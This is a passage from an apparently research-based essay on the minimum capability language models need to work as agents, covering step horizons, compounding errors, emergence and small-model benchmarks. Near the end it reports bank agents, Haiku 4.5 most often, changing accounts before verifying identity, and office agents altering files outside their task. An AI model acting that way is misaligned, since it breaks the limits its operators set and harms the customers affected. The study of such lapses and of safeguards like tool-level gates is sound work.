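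If $S$ included scaffolds like these, the floor would be close to zero for any task that somebody had already worked out. The floor is more interesting when $S$ contains only task-general scaffolds. *Improving Environment-Agnostic Agents* (2026) applies a workable test of generality, requiring that the code, prompts and starting tools stay the same in every environment and that developers add no control logic for any particular one. Held-out tasks, which the developers have not seen, make the test stricter. Of the 17 agent benchmarks that Kapoor and colleagues examined, only five had or planned held-out material suited to the generality the benchmark aimed for. $S$ must also exclude scaffolds that call a more competent model as a tool, because the weak model could then pass the work on to it.

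With a perfect verifier and unlimited tries, a random text generator will eventually produce any correct program, so the floor for every checkable task is zero unless the number of tries is limited. With a vocabulary of 100,000 tokens, the chance of hitting one particular 20-token correction is 1 in $10^{100}$ per try, so any realistic limit rules the generator out. ARC-AGI-3 used a practical version of this check, running random play for up to a million steps and requiring that it never beat a level beyond the introductory one.

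Real models lie between those extremes. Kapoor and colleagues cite results showing that the accuracy of AlphaCode, a competitive programming system, rose from close to 0% without retries to over 15% with a thousand retries and over 30% with a million. Whether AlphaCode was above the floor for such problems depends on how many retries the user is willing to pay for.

A fixed workflow that calls a model at each step is harder to classify. Anthropic groups workflows and agents together as "agentic systems", and Kasirzadeh and Gabriel count programs that only execute predefined workflows as a type of agent that may need little oversight. A workflow for processing invoices doesn't meet the condition that the model chooses the actions, because the programmer chose them. But a workflow can also be general. BabyAGI always ran the same three prompts in the same order, but the model decided what went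 on the task list. The order of the prompts matters less than whether the model or the programmer decides what happens in the outside world. A programmer could write a harmful workflow for a model far below the floor, so keeping models below it would not prevent every automated misuse.

Finally, an agent that succeeds once in a hundred tries and can retry unnoticed fails almost any standard on a single run. But a loop that restarts the agent after each failure is itself a scaffold, and a hundred independent tries succeed at least once 63% of the time. If the budget covers a hundred runs and something signals success, the agent and loop together count as a functioning agent at $s = 50\%$. This works only when failed attempts leave the situation unchanged. *Dynamic Risk Assessments for Offensive Cybersecurity Agents* (2025) makes this distinction for hacking, between what it calls stateful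 environments, where the attacker has one chance to break in, and non-stateful ones, where the attacker can try repeatedly. A task set therefore has to specify what a failed attempt changes.

### Useful and dangerous success rates

A dangerous agent may need a much lower success rate than a useful one because it can retry. A company that uses an agent for its accounts must find and correct the mistakes, and at a success rate of 1% it would be better off doing the accounts itself. At the same rate, an attacker who tries one trick on a thousand targets can ignore the 990 failures if nobody notices them.

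Other dangerous tasks need a higher success rate than most useful work. An agent that has to stay hidden inside a company's network for a month may be shut out after one conspicuous mistake, whereas a programmer can discard a bad patch and ask for another. The floor for a particular harm depends on how many attempts the attacker gets and on the consequences of a failure, so no single value of $s$ applies to all dangerous tasks.

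### General competence and agent skills

A model can also fail inside a scaffold because it lacks a narrow skill, such as writing tool calls in the expected format. That failure is weak evidence about its general competence, meaning its ability to understand a problem and choose a sensible next step.

*Continual-ARC* (2026) describes an untrained Qwen model that could solve some puzzles but struggled to operate an elaborate scaffold. On 100 puzzles in which the solver works out a rule from example grids, it solved 31 in a simple loop without memory but only 18 in the elaborate scaffold. Training it to imitate a stronger model raised its score in that scaffold to between 47 and 52. With the stronger model's guidance but no training, it solved between 22 and 33. So the training taught it to operate the scaffold and also something about the puzzles.

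Sometimes changing the scaffold is enough to fix an agent's mistakes. Anthropic's coding agent made mistakes with relative file paths, which depend on the current folder, after it moved to a different folder. The developers changed the tool to require full paths, and the mistakes stopped. A tester should try an easier interface and, where possible, fine-tuning before concluding that a model is too weak.

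Base competence is hard to express as a single number, because two models with the same general ability can differ in agent skills, so one may work at a level where the other fails. The floor is the level of the weakest model that works. That level is the relevant one for a compute cap, since one suitable model is enough. A claim about a floor should also state whether users may fine-tune the model. *Small Language Models are the Future of Agentic AI* (2025) argues that agents use only a narrow part of a model's abilities, so a small model fine-tuned for that part would be enough. It acknowledges the objection that even narrow tasks may benefit from a broad understanding of language and the world. The argument is more convincing for filling in booking forms than for debugging, where nobody knows in advance which abilities the next fault will require.

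### A threshold, a steep rise or a practical minimum

People who say that agents need a minimum level of ability may have different curves of success against ability in mind. Some may mean a sharp threshold, where a small increase in ability takes models from failing at nearly everything in $T$ to succeeding at nearly everything. Others may mean a steep but smooth rise, where models of intermediate ability have intermediate success rates. Comparing only two models, such as GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, can't distinguish these curves.

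A practical minimum is the capability level at which the curve, whatever its shape, reaches the success rate that somebody needs. The floor $F$ is a minimum of this kind, so it exists even if nothing special happens to models at that level. Showing that there is a floor is therefore easy, and it is more informative to find out where it lies and how far better scaffolds or larger budgets can lower it. The floor also varies with the purpose. Epoch AI points out that many tasks that take people an hour or even ten minutes remain unautomated, because time horizons differ between domains, shrink when users need more reliability, and are measured on separate tasks, while real jobs bundle many tasks together.

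The effect of a compute cap depends on how steeply success rises with training compute. Suppose an attacker needs a 5% success rate and a business needs 95% on similar tasks. If success rises from 5% to 95% over a tenfold increase in training compute, the attacker needs a tenth of the compute the business needs. If the rise takes a thousandfold increase, the attacker needs only a thousandth, and a cap that stops the attacker would have to be a thousand times lower than the business could accept.

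## How small differences in per-step reliability look like a threshold

Users of an agent mostly see whether it finishes the task. On a long task, the chance of finishing depends so heavily on per-step reliability (the probability of getting one step right) that a steady improvement in reliability can look like a sudden leap.

### The step horizon

Suppose an agent gets each step right with probability $p$, errors at different steps are independent, and any error ruins the task. The chance of completing $n$ steps is then $p$ multiplied by itself $n$ times, or $p^n$. The step horizon is the number of steps at which this chance has fallen to a chosen level $s$. Setting $p^n = s$ and taking logarithms gives $n \ln p = \ln s$, so

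$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With $s$ at 50%, the step horizon is about 7 steps for $p = 0.9$, 69 for 0.99 and 693 for 0.999. When errors are rare, the 50% horizon is roughly 0.69 divided by the error rate, so cutting the error rate to a tenth makes the horizon about ten times as long.

*The Illusion of Diminishing Returns* (Sinha, Arun and colleagues, 2025) derives this formula and draws the optimistic conclusion that once reliability is high, tiny gains in it produce large gains in length. Raising reliability from 0.90 to 0.91 adds less than one step to the horizon, while raising it from 0.98 to 0.99 doubles the horizon from 34 steps to 69. The AI researcher Yann LeCun had made similar assumptions in a 2023 talk with a slide titled "Autoregressive LLMs are Doomed", and they do imply that any error rate above zero ruins a long enough task.

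Now suppose a developer halves the error rate with each new model.

| Model | Per-step error | 50% step horizon | Success on 10 steps | Success on 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10% | 7 | 35% | 0.003% |
| 2 | 5% | 14 | 60% | 0.6% |
| 3 | 2.5% | 27 | 78% | 8% |
| 4 | 1.25% | 55 | 88% | 28% |
| 5 | 0.63% | 111 | 94% | 53% |
| 6 | 0.31% | 221 | 97% | 73% |

On 100-step tasks, the first two of these models are useless, the third is poor, and the sixth succeeds nearly three times in four. Testing the same models on 10-step tasks shows smaller and smaller gains, which may lead a tester to conclude that progress is ending.

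The rise is steep, but it is not a sharp threshold. Raising success from 5% to 95% requires cutting the error rate by a factor of about 58 (the ratio of ln 0.05 to ln 0.95). This factor is the same for tasks of any length, although the rise happens at lower error rates for longer tasks. The formula doesn't determine how much training compute a 58-fold reduction takes. If the error rate were inversely proportional to compute, it would take 58 times as much, and if it were inversely proportional to the square root of compute, about 3,400 times as much. In the second case, far more compute would separate a model that meets the needs of an attacker who requires 5% success from one that meets the needs of a business that requires 95%.

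### Emergent abilities and all-or-nothing scoring

A similar dispute arose earlier about language models without scaffolds. *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (Wei, Tay and colleagues, 2022) called an ability emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it, so nobody could predict it by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?* (Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo, 2023) argued that the apparent leaps come mainly from how researchers score the answers.

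Their argument starts from the fact that prediction error falls smoothly as models grow, which implies that the chance $p$ of getting any one token right rises smoothly. If a test requires $L$ correct tokens and gives no partial credit, the score is roughly $p^L$. The arithmetic is the same as for the step horizon, with tokens in place of steps.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested four GPT-3 models, from 350 million to 175 billion parameters, on multiplying two-digit numbers and adding four-digit ones. When they counted only exact answers, the ability appeared suddenly for answers of four or five digits. When they counted wrong tokens in the same outputs, the models improved steadily with size. A larger test set also showed that the small models gave exactly right answers more often than chance, though a smaller test would have recorded their accuracy as zero. In BIG-Bench, a collection of language-model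 tests, over 92% of the abilities earlier researchers had labelled emergent appeared under just two metrics, both all-or-nothing.

When performance is measured by counting wrong tokens, a smooth curve may reflect credit for answers that nobody could use. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives the example of 4237 + 5487 = 9724. The answer 2724 has only one wrong token but is off by 7,000.

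There is also evidence of sudden change that scoring doesn't explain. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked models' scores on two multiple-choice exams during training. The scores began to improve only once prediction error had fallen below a threshold, even when the metric was the probability that the model gave to the correct choice. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities* (2025), models trained to add numbers still fell into two separate groups under a continuous measure of error. A review, *Understanding AI from the Inside* (November 2026), concludes that the choice of metric explains some reported cases of emergence but not all of them.

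All-or-nothing scoring often matches what an agent's task requires. A payment sent to the wrong account has failed, however well the agent handled the other steps. A sudden jump in usefulness can therefore be real even if the underlying model improved gradually.

A developer who tracks only the pass rate could miss most of the gradual improvement that comes before success, but partial credit can reveal it. *Long-Horizon-Terminal-Bench* (2026) ran 17 leading models in the same scaffold on command-line tasks that took an average of 89 minutes and 9.8 million tokens per run. The best model, Grok 4.5, passed 28.3% of the time and the average was 6.4%, but subtask scores showed that many of the failed runs had made real progress.

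### Recovery

The formula treats every error as fatal, and many errors are not. If an agent makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each step and repairs a fraction $r$ of its errors, the rate of fatal errors is only $\varepsilon(1-r)$, and the horizon becomes

$$H_s = \frac{\ln s}{\ln\big(1-\varepsilon(1-r)\big)}$$

An agent that errs on 5% of steps and repairs nothing has a 50% horizon of about 14 steps. If it repairs 90% of its errors, the rate of fatal errors falls to 0.5% and the horizon rises to about 138 steps. As with per-step reliability, improvements in recovery lengthen the horizon most when the rate is already high. Repairing half of all errors doubles the horizon, while repairing 99% multiplies it by about a hundred. Kwa and colleagues saw better recovery in o1 than in GPT-4, and this alone could have lengthened horizons considerably.

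In *When to Intervene?*, Duan, Jia and colleagues (2026) measured how often agents that operate websites and desktop programs recover from their errors. In one run, an agent looking up a flight clicked on the browser's address bar instead of the departure field and typed "SEA". It noticed the mistake at the next step and was back on the airline's site three steps later. Across 1,259 runs, agents repaired 725 of 1,403 errors, or 52%, without help.

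At that rate, the agent that errs on 5% of its steps would have a horizon of about 28 steps, not 138. The estimate may be too low, because not every unrepaired error is fatal. The repair rate may also change during a run, since Duan and colleagues found that repairing one error can help an agent recover from later errors of the same type.

### Adding up numbers for a hundred turns

Sinha and colleagues tested how well models keep up a simple task that requires no planning or outside knowledge. The prompt contains a dictionary that assigns each of a hundred five-letter words a whole number between −99 and 99. At each turn, the model receives a word, looks up its number and adds it to a running total. If the words are "alarm" (88), "coach" (−31), "doubt" (−64) and "cable" (−32), the correct replies are 88, 57, −7 and −39. The sequence of words serves as the plan, so a wrong total is a failure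 of execution.

The researchers ran Qwen3 models with 4, 8, 14 and 32 billion parameters and Gemma 3 models with 4, 12 and 27 billion, without letting them reason before they answered. All except the two 4-billion models were nearly perfect on the first step, so a single-step test would have shown little difference between most of the models. But larger models lasted for many more turns, and the benefit of size showed no sign of levelling off, although there were at most four sizes per family to compare.

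Even the best of them, Qwen3-32B, fell below a 50% chance of an error-free run within 15 turns. A model with a constant reliability of 99% per step would take 69 turns to fall that far. Reaching 50% in 15 turns corresponds to an average reliability of about 95.5% per step, so reliability must have fallen along the way.

The models did the lookup and the addition almost perfectly when they had no running total to keep, so neither operation caused the drop in accuracy. The cause could have been the growing length of the prompt or the model's own earlier mistakes. To separate the two, the researchers rewrote the history so that a chosen share of the earlier answers was wrong, and measured accuracy at turn 100. Accuracy was lower than at the start even with an entirely correct history, so length does some harm. It fell further as the share of wrong answers increased.

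Sinha and colleagues call this second effect self-conditioning. A text full of mistakes is likely to continue with another mistake. Increasing model size fixed only the first problem. Models with more than 200 billion parameters, including Kimi K2 and DeepSeek-V3, were almost perfect at turn 100 when the history was correct, but still got worse when it contained errors.

Something similar happens with tools. In *Feedback That Backfires*, Gumaan (2026) measured how likely six small models, with 135 million to 1.7 billion parameters, were to repeat a tool call that had just failed. Among four candidate calls, the probability of the failed one rose from 0.06 before the attempt to 0.54 after the scaffold recorded the call and its error message. Having the call's text in the prompt accounted for 83% of the increase, and telling the models not to repeat the call didn't help. Replacing the text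 with a description of what had gone wrong removed 76% of the effect. So the standard practice of keeping failed calls in the prompt may have contributed to the repetitive loops of 2023, though GPT-4 was far larger than these models.

Self-conditioning also undermines calculations that treat retries as independent. Gumaan cites a model by Yang (2026), fitted to SWE-bench Verified results, in which a retry has about seven times the error rate if the failed attempt is still in its context.

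### What thinking changes

Qwen3 models can run in a thinking mode, where they reason before answering, as they learned to do through reinforcement learning. In that mode self-conditioning disappeared, and accuracy at turn 100 stayed the same even when every answer in the history was wrong. Asking Gemma 3 models to think step by step did not remove self-conditioning.

Sinha and colleagues suggest that reinforcement learning may move a model away from likely continuations and towards correct answers. They also noticed that the models' reasoning didn't refer to earlier answers, which suggests that the models recalculated the total each time. They could do this with a running sum because all the words were still in the prompt. An agent that overwrote the wrong file twenty steps ago can't ignore its mistake in the same way, so the result may not carry over fully to agent work. Sinha and colleagues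 judged that between 20% and 48% of annotated failures from three agent benchmarks resembled self-conditioning, but this is a rough estimate based on written descriptions.

Thinking also lets a model do more in a single turn. The researchers gave models longer and longer lists of words and looked for the longest list that each could add up correctly at least 80% of the time. Without reasoning, even DeepSeek-V3 and Kimi K2 couldn't get past six words. The reasoning models went much further:

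| Model | Steps in one turn at 80% accuracy |
|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 120 |
| Grok 4 | 384 |
| Claude 4 Sonnet | 432 |
| GPT-5 | 2,176 |

If errors were independent, these figures would imply a per-step reliability of about 99.95% for Claude 4 Sonnet and 99.99% for GPT-5. On that assumption, a difference of 0.04 percentage points makes GPT-5's horizon five times as long as Claude 4 Sonnet's.

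Parallel sampling was a poor substitute for a larger model or step-by-step reasoning. When the 12-billion-parameter Gemma 3 model used as many tokens on separate answers as it would have used on step-by-step reasoning, taking a majority vote improved its results only slightly.

An agent that can't do this task reliably will struggle with long tasks, but success at it proves little about messier ones, because the model never has to choose between actions and the scoring gives no credit for correcting a mistake later.

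### Does the error rate stay constant on real tasks?

Real tasks don't come divided into numbered steps, but human time can take the place of steps. Forethought's *Is There a Half-Life for the Success Rates of AI Agents?* (2025), an essay by the philosopher Toby Ord, applied this idea to METR's data. Ord assumed that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute that the task would take a human. Success then falls with task length $t$ in the way that a radioactive element decays, and the 50% time horizon $h$ is the agent's half-life:

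$$P(t) = 2^{-t/h}$$

Under this model, doubling the length of a task squares the chance of success. The 80% horizon is about 1/3 of the 50% horizon, the 90% horizon is about 1/7, and the 99% horizon is about 1/70. Claude 3.7 Sonnet had a 50% horizon of 59 minutes, which implies an 80% horizon of 19 minutes. METR estimated 15 minutes, a small difference given the noise in the data. Overall, the model fitted the data about as well as METR's logistic curve, using one fitted parameter per agent instead of two.

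It didn't fit people as well. They completed about half of the tasks that took an hour and a half, which would imply a 6% success rate at twelve hours, but they actually succeeded more than 20% of the time. Ord suggested that people might be better at correcting earlier mistakes. The data may also have mixed people of different ability, in which case the weaker ones would drop out early and leave a stronger group on the long tasks.

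Ord has since given up the constant rate for AI agents too. Ord, in *Hazard Rates for AI Agents Decline as a Task Goes On* (February 2026), accepts a reanalysis by Gus Hamilton, who fitted the METR data with a Weibull curve. This is a standard tool for studying how long things last before they fail, and it adds a shape parameter $k$:

$$P(t) = 2^{-(t/h)^k}$$

If $k$ is 1, this is the half-life model. If $k$ is below 1, the failure rate falls as the task goes on. Hamilton's estimates of $k$ were below 1 for every AI model, mostly near 0.6, and 0.37 for humans. The table shows what each value implies for an agent or person with a 50% horizon of one hour.

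| Length of task | Constant failure rate ($k$ = 1) | Typical AI agent ($k$ = 0.6) | Humans ($k$ = 0.37) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 6 minutes | 93% | 84% | 74% |
| 1 hour | 50% | 50% | 50% |
| 4 hours | 6% | 20% | 31% |
| 16 hours | 0.002% | 3% | 14% |

At four hours, the Weibull curve gives an agent a 20% success rate, three times that of the half-life model. METR's logistic curve with a slope of 1 also gives 20%, so the Weibull and logistic curves are hard to tell apart in the middle of the range, but they differ widely at the extremes. According to Ord, the 99% horizon is one-twentieth as long on the Weibull curve as on METR's, and there isn't enough evidence in the data to tell which is right, so nobody knows how far today's agents are from working with 99% reliability.

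Ord also notes that $k$ hardly changed as models improved. Newer models fail less often at every task length, but their failures are still spread over short and long tasks in much the same way.

An agent's failure rate can fall over the course of a task even if the agent doesn't become more reliable as it works. This happens if it finds some tasks easy and others impossible, because it fails the impossible ones whatever their length. GPT-5 consistently succeeds on some tasks near its horizon and consistently fails others, which suggests this explanation. If each run were a coin toss, eight runs of the same task would all have the same result less than 1% of the time. Much of the variation in METR's data therefore comes from differences between tasks rather than random slips.

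### Ten models at four task lengths

Khanal, Tao and Zhou (2026), in *Beyond pass@1*, varied task length directly. They built 396 tasks in software engineering, web research and document processing, and sorted them by how long a person would need. Ten open models attempted each task three times in each of two scaffolds, for a total of 23,392 completed runs. These are the success rates in the simpler scaffold, a plain agent loop:

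| Model | Under 5 min | 5–30 min | 30–120 min | Over 2 hours |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GLM-4.5 Air | 95% | 90% | 79% | 67% |
| Kimi K2.5 | 94% | 96% | 79% | 80% |
| MiniMax M2.5 | 94% | 94% | 82% | 83% |
| DeepSeek V3 | 93% | 93% | 85% | 80% |
| Qwen3 32B | 81% | 60% | 44% | 52% |
| Qwen3 30B | 76% | 48% | 22% | 34% |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 75% | 44% | 37% | 55% |
| Mistral Small 24B | 74% | 53% | 63% | 56% |
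| Mistral Nemo 12B | 54% | 12% | 12% | 8% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 25% | 9% | 2% | 8% |

The ranking of the models changes with task length. GLM-4.5 Air is first on the shortest tasks and fourth on the longest, while Mistral Small rises from eighth to fifth. Many of these changes are within the margin of error, which is as much as ten percentage points either way, but some are larger. Qwen3 30B and Llama 3.3 70B are almost level on the shortest tasks and 20 points apart on the longest. A short test can mislead someone choosing a model for long tasks. The Qwen3 models ran with thinking switched off, which may have exposed them to self-conditioning.

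Khanal and colleagues' own baseline doesn't support their conclusion that success falls faster than compounding predicts because one error makes others more likely. The baseline treats a 30–120 minute task as four short ones, so a model that succeeds on short tasks with probability $p$ should succeed on these with probability $p^4$. Eight of the ten models did better than that, and Mistral Small succeeded on 63% of these tasks, compared with a predicted 30%. The longer tasks also take people at least six times as long as the short ones, and using that multiple instead of four would predict even lower success. The average across models didn't fall between the last two columns. These results look more like Hamilton's declining failure rate.

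Part of the explanation is that human time is a poor measure of the number of steps. A document task that takes a person 45 to 60 minutes may need only four to eight tool calls, while a software task of the same length needs 15 to 25. The average partial-credit score fell from 0.90 on the shortest software tasks to 0.44 on the longest, but only from 0.74 to 0.71 on document tasks, roughly as expected if errors compound over steps.

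The second scaffold added a notepad where the model could save notes, and it inserted all of them into every later prompt. On tasks longer than 30 minutes, six of the ten models scored worse with the notepad and the other four scored about the same. Kimi K2.5 and Mistral Small had the largest losses. Khanal and colleagues think that writing and rereading the notes used up steps and context that the agents needed for the work. The limits on steps and tokens were fairly tight, so a larger budget or a more selective memory might do better.

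### What compounding cannot explain

Compounding can explain why two good models that look alike on short tasks differ greatly on long ones. It doesn't explain why Llama 3.1 8B fails three quarters of the tasks that take a person under five minutes, let alone why some very small models never begin to act, because these models already fail at the first few steps.

Long tasks may also require different abilities from short ones. In *The Long-Horizon Task Mirage?*, Wang, Bai and colleagues (2026) lengthened tasks in a controlled way and examined more than 3,100 runs by agents built on GPT-5 and Claude 4 models. As the tasks grew longer, planning errors and forgotten constraints made up a larger share of the failures. If a long task were only a string of short ones, there would be more failures, but the mix of causes should stay roughly the same. The exact proportions are uncertain because a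 language model assigned the causes, and the researchers checked its judgments against human ones on only 40 runs.

*The Horizon Gap* (Chen, Wang and Qu, 2026), a survey of 1,547 papers, lists as an open question whether any general theory can predict reliability on long tasks. One obstacle is that steps differ in difficulty, and an average hides this. Suppose one agent gets each of 100 steps right 97% of the time. A second agent gets each of 99 steps right 99.9% of the time, but gets the remaining step, such as finding the cause of an obscure bug, right only 5% of the time. Both complete about 5% of such tasks. If a better scaffold halves the routine errors of both, the first agent's success rate rises to 22%, while the second agent's stays at about 5%.

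## What agents built on very small models do wrong

Weak models might fail in different ways from strong ones, for example by never calling a tool, or by making the same call until the budget runs out. A scaffold that catches errors does little for an agent that isn't attempting the task. If weak models only made more errors per step, their failed runs would look like those of strong models, except that the fatal error would come sooner, and catching errors could help both in much the same way.

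### Six levels of difficulty

*AgentFloor* (Karmakar and Chatterjee, 2026) looks for the point at which small models stop working as agents. It has 30 tasks at six levels, and each level adds one demand. The first level needs no tools, the second needs one tool call, and the third needs two calls, where the later call uses the result of the earlier one. At the fourth level, the right next step depends on an intermediate result, which the paper calls branching. The fifth requires combining several sources and recovering when they conflict, and the sixth requires a long plan that respects a set of constraints throughout. All tasks use the same eight tools and a small in-memory database, so no website can change during a run.

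The researchers tested 16 open models, with 0.27 to 32 billion parameters, alongside OpenAI's GPT-5. They scored 16,542 runs, including those from follow-up experiments. The table gives success rates for some of the models.

| Model | Parameters | No tools | One call | Two-call chain | Branching | Several sources | Long planning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| FunctionGemma | 0.27B | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% | 0% |
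| Qwen3 | 0.6B | 80% | 44% | 39% | 4% | 8% | 0% |
| Qwen3.5 | 2B | 44% | 68% | 80% | 40% | 32% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 | 3B | 72% | 88% | 56% | 16% | 20% | 4% |
| Gemma 4 | 4B | 68% | 96% | 76% | 32% | 4% | 0% |
| Ministral 3 | 8B | 75% | 84% | 84% | 56% | 16% | 16% |
| Ministral 3 | 14B | 49% | 24% | 28% | 4% | 4% | 4% |
| Mistral Small 3.2 | 24B | 96% | 93% | 16% | 8% | 12% | 0% |
| Gemma 4 | 26B | 100% | 96% | 72% | 59% | 32% | 0% |
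| GPT-5 | not published | 80% | 98% | 82% | 51% | 42% | 10% |

Models of 3 or 4 billion parameters already get most single tool calls right. Success drops most steeply when a task requires branching. Averaged over all 16 open models, it is 72% on single calls, 57% on two-call chains and 23% on branching tasks.

The 14-billion-parameter Qwen3 model gets 92% of single-call tasks right, 84% of two-call chains, and only 16% of branching tasks. The result for chains is almost exactly what two independent calls would give, but compounding errors can't explain the drop on branching tasks. Those tasks allow six steps, and even if every task needed all six, independent calls would still succeed 61% of the time. Choosing the next step based on a result therefore looks like a separate ability, which small models have much less of. GPT-5 also falls from 82% to 51%, though, so large models don't fully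 have it either.

The individual percentages are rough. Each figure for an open model covers five tasks, with five wordings of each task and five runs of each wording. The models ran at temperature 0, so repeated runs tend to give the same result. Most of the figures are multiples of 4%, as they would be if all five runs agreed. Each percentage therefore effectively rests on about 25 different prompts.

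Over all 30 tasks, GPT-5 and the 26-billion-parameter Gemma 4 model had nearly the same success rate, about 60%. On long planning tasks, they failed in different ways. GPT-5 gave up after at least two successful tool calls in 39% of its runs, and after one call or none in another 24%. It ran out of steps in 8% and never called a nonexistent tool. Gemma 4 ran out of steps in 41% of its runs and called nonexistent tools in 36%.

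This difference affects which fixes can help. Karmakar and Chatterjee doubled GPT-5's step limit on the two hardest levels, and only one of the ten tasks improved, from one success in nine to four. They expect that a longer limit would just let Gemma 4 invent more tools. They didn't test this, but it would be worth testing because two runs in five ended at the limit.

A more elaborate procedure gives a weak model more instructions to follow correctly. A prompt that told the model to plan first, then execute the plan, then submit an answer lowered the success rate of all four models that received it, by 5 percentage points for the large Gemma 4 model and by 33 for the 8-billion-parameter Ministral. Ministral followed the instruction not to call tools while planning, but then wrote its final answer in prose without starting to execute the plan.

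### Answering in prose instead of acting

In *When Agents Fail to Act*, Huang, Malwe and Wang (2026) looked more closely at models that never start a task. They ran 1,980 invoice-checking tasks through a system of three agents that read the invoice, query and update a database, and decide whether the records match. Qwen2.5 models succeeded 14% of the time at 3 billion parameters, 57% at 7 billion, 97% at 14 billion, 100% at 32 billion and 95% at 72 billion.

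The researchers read 200 failed runs from three of the weakest models. In about 68% of them, the model wrote prose when it should have called a tool. For example, it stated a payment amount as if it had looked it up in the database. In the other 32%, it tried to call a tool but got the name wrong, broke the required format or made up parameters.

The rise from 14% to 97% over less than a fivefold increase in size is less convincing evidence of a threshold than it first appears. On the 990 tasks with images, the 3-billion-parameter model failed to start the database update 881 times but never failed to start the tool that reads the invoice. The 7-billion-parameter model failed to start the reading tool 369 times and the update only 30 times. If general competence were the limit, the larger model should have been at least as good at both steps. It seems more likely that each model responded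 badly to a particular prompt, in which case rewording the prompts could change the results a good deal. Size was also a poor guide to performance across model families. Functionary, a 70-billion-parameter model, scored 53%, slightly less than the Qwen2.5 model a tenth its size.

*Three Roles, One Model* (2026) reports that many of an 8-billion-parameter model's failures were mechanical, such as mishandling logins or not matching the format a tool required. A scaffold that dealt with such problems roughly doubled the model's success rate. The remaining failures had more to do with reasoning.

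Removing a visible fault doesn't always help an agent solve more tasks. Gumaan had a Qwen2.5 model with half a billion parameters attempt 24 short office tasks. It solved 42% of them, and 31% of its failed tool calls were exact copies of an earlier failed call. Gumaan then prevented the model from outputting any call that had already failed. Exact repeats fell to 8%, and the share of runs that ended in a loop fell from 29% to 12%, but the model still solved 42% of the tasks. It didn't use the freed steps any better, partly because 18% of its actions were prose where the scaffold expected a tool call.

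Telling the model not to repeat itself had no clear effect on repetition, as in Gumaan's earlier measurements, but success rose to 58%, a difference of four tasks. Gumaan offers no firm explanation for the increase.

### Stuck before the first change

Longer tasks show more clearly how an agent fails to get started. *Declarative Skills for AI Agents in Knowledge-Grounded Tool-Use Workflows* (Lim, Sharudin and colleagues, 2026) uses 97 customer-service tasks at a simulated bank, with a second language model playing the customer. The agent has to identify the customer, verify their identity, apply the bank's written policies and make changes such as filing a dispute or closing an account. A task takes between nine and ten tool calls on average, and the agent passes only if the database ends up in exactly the right state.

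One study ran three small open models from 2026 in a plain agent loop, with all the policy documents they needed already in the prompt, and compared them with four stronger models.

| Model | Parameters | Tasks completed | State-changing calls per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| LFM-2.5 | 8.5B | 6.3% | 0.54 |
| Granite 4.1 | 8.8B | 3.9% | 0.53 |
| Gemma 4 | 11.9B | 6.5% | 0.33 |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | not given | 12.6% | 4.67 |
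| Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite | not given | 28.1% | 3.50 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | not given | 37.9% | 4.32 |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | not given | 46.2% | 5.34 |

As the last column shows, the small models rarely made a wrong change to the database because they rarely made any change. Gemma 4 made 78 lookups for every change, while the stronger models made one or two.

Many of the small models' runs ended at the 60-step limit. This happened in 82 of 92 runs with Gemma 4, 21 of 95 with LFM-2.5 and 13 of 51 with Granite 4.1, but in at most two runs with each of the stronger models. In almost all the runs that reached the limit, the model made the same call with the same inputs at least five times. In one of them, all 27 of Gemma 4's tool calls looked up the same customer by the same name.

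LFM-2.5 called tools that did not exist. Granite 4.1 returned neither text nor a tool call on 49% of the tasks, so its score covers only the 51 tasks where it produced something to evaluate.

The success rates deserve less weight than the calls per task, because Lim and colleagues report Haiku 4.5's success rate as 12.6% in this comparison but 25.0% in their main experiment, under what appear to be the same conditions. A discrepancy of that size would not eliminate the roughly tenfold gap between the models in calls per task.

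### The capability window

Lim and colleagues ran the small models because of a safety question. The bank's agent must verify a customer's identity before it changes anything. Haiku 4.5 broke this rule in 41.7% of tasks when it had the right documents, while the Gemini and DeepSeek models broke it in 3% to 4%. The small models had hardly any opportunity to break it.

The researchers conclude that models within a "capability window" are competent enough to act but not reliable enough to follow the procedure. Less capable models do nothing that needs preventing, and more capable ones mostly follow the procedure unprompted. If this is right, agents just above the minimum level of competence are not the safest ones.

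However, a model's overall ability doesn't determine whether it falls in the window. In the main experiment, Qwen3.5 Flash completed 21% of the tasks and broke the rule 10% of the time, Haiku 4.5 completed 25% and broke it 42% of the time, and Gemini 3.1 Flash-Lite completed 28% and broke it 3% of the time. Following procedure seems to be partly separate from overall ability. Only Haiku 4.5 was far inside the window, so the location of the window's edges is guesswork.

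Better models can also make unwanted changes. *WorldBench* (Ranaldi, Shen and colleagues, 2026) tested nine agents on 1,600 office tasks in seven languages. All nine, including the best, often produced the requested result but also changed files they should have left alone.

In their main experiment, Lim and colleagues compared ways of getting an agent to follow procedure. One was to add skill files, plain-language instructions for handling each kind of request, to the prompt. Another was a state machine, in which ordinary code moves the agent through phases such as verification and execution and limits the tools available in each. They tested both methods and a plain loop with five models.

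Over the whole experiment, skill files made almost no difference to success. Of the 144 tasks that only one of the two agents completed, the agent with skill files completed 73 and the plain loop completed 71. Skill files lowered success when the prompt already contained the right policy documents, and the agent using them completed only 42% of these tasks. They raised success when the agent had to search for the documents and often missed some, and its share rose to 63%. The researchers infer that instructions help when they supply information the agent would otherwise lack.

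Skill files also cut Haiku 4.5's rule-breaking from 41.7% to 15.6% of tasks, but its success fell from 25.0% to 15.6%.

The state machine did worse. With the documents provided, it significantly lowered success for four of the five models. It also did not guarantee that the rule held, because the model could still make a change before verification if the code misidentified the agent's phase.

The researchers then tried a much simpler safeguard. A tool-level gate leaves every choice to the model but blocks any state-changing call until the identity check has succeeded. They tested the gate with DeepSeek V4 Pro only:

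| Scaffold | Tasks completed | Tasks with a change before verification | Cost per task |
|---|---|---|---|
| Plain loop | 46.2% | 4.3% | $0.009 |
| Skill files | 48.4% | 5.4% | $0.012 |
| State machine | 20.0% | 4.4% | $0.016 |
| Tool-level gate | 49.0% | 0% | $0.022 |

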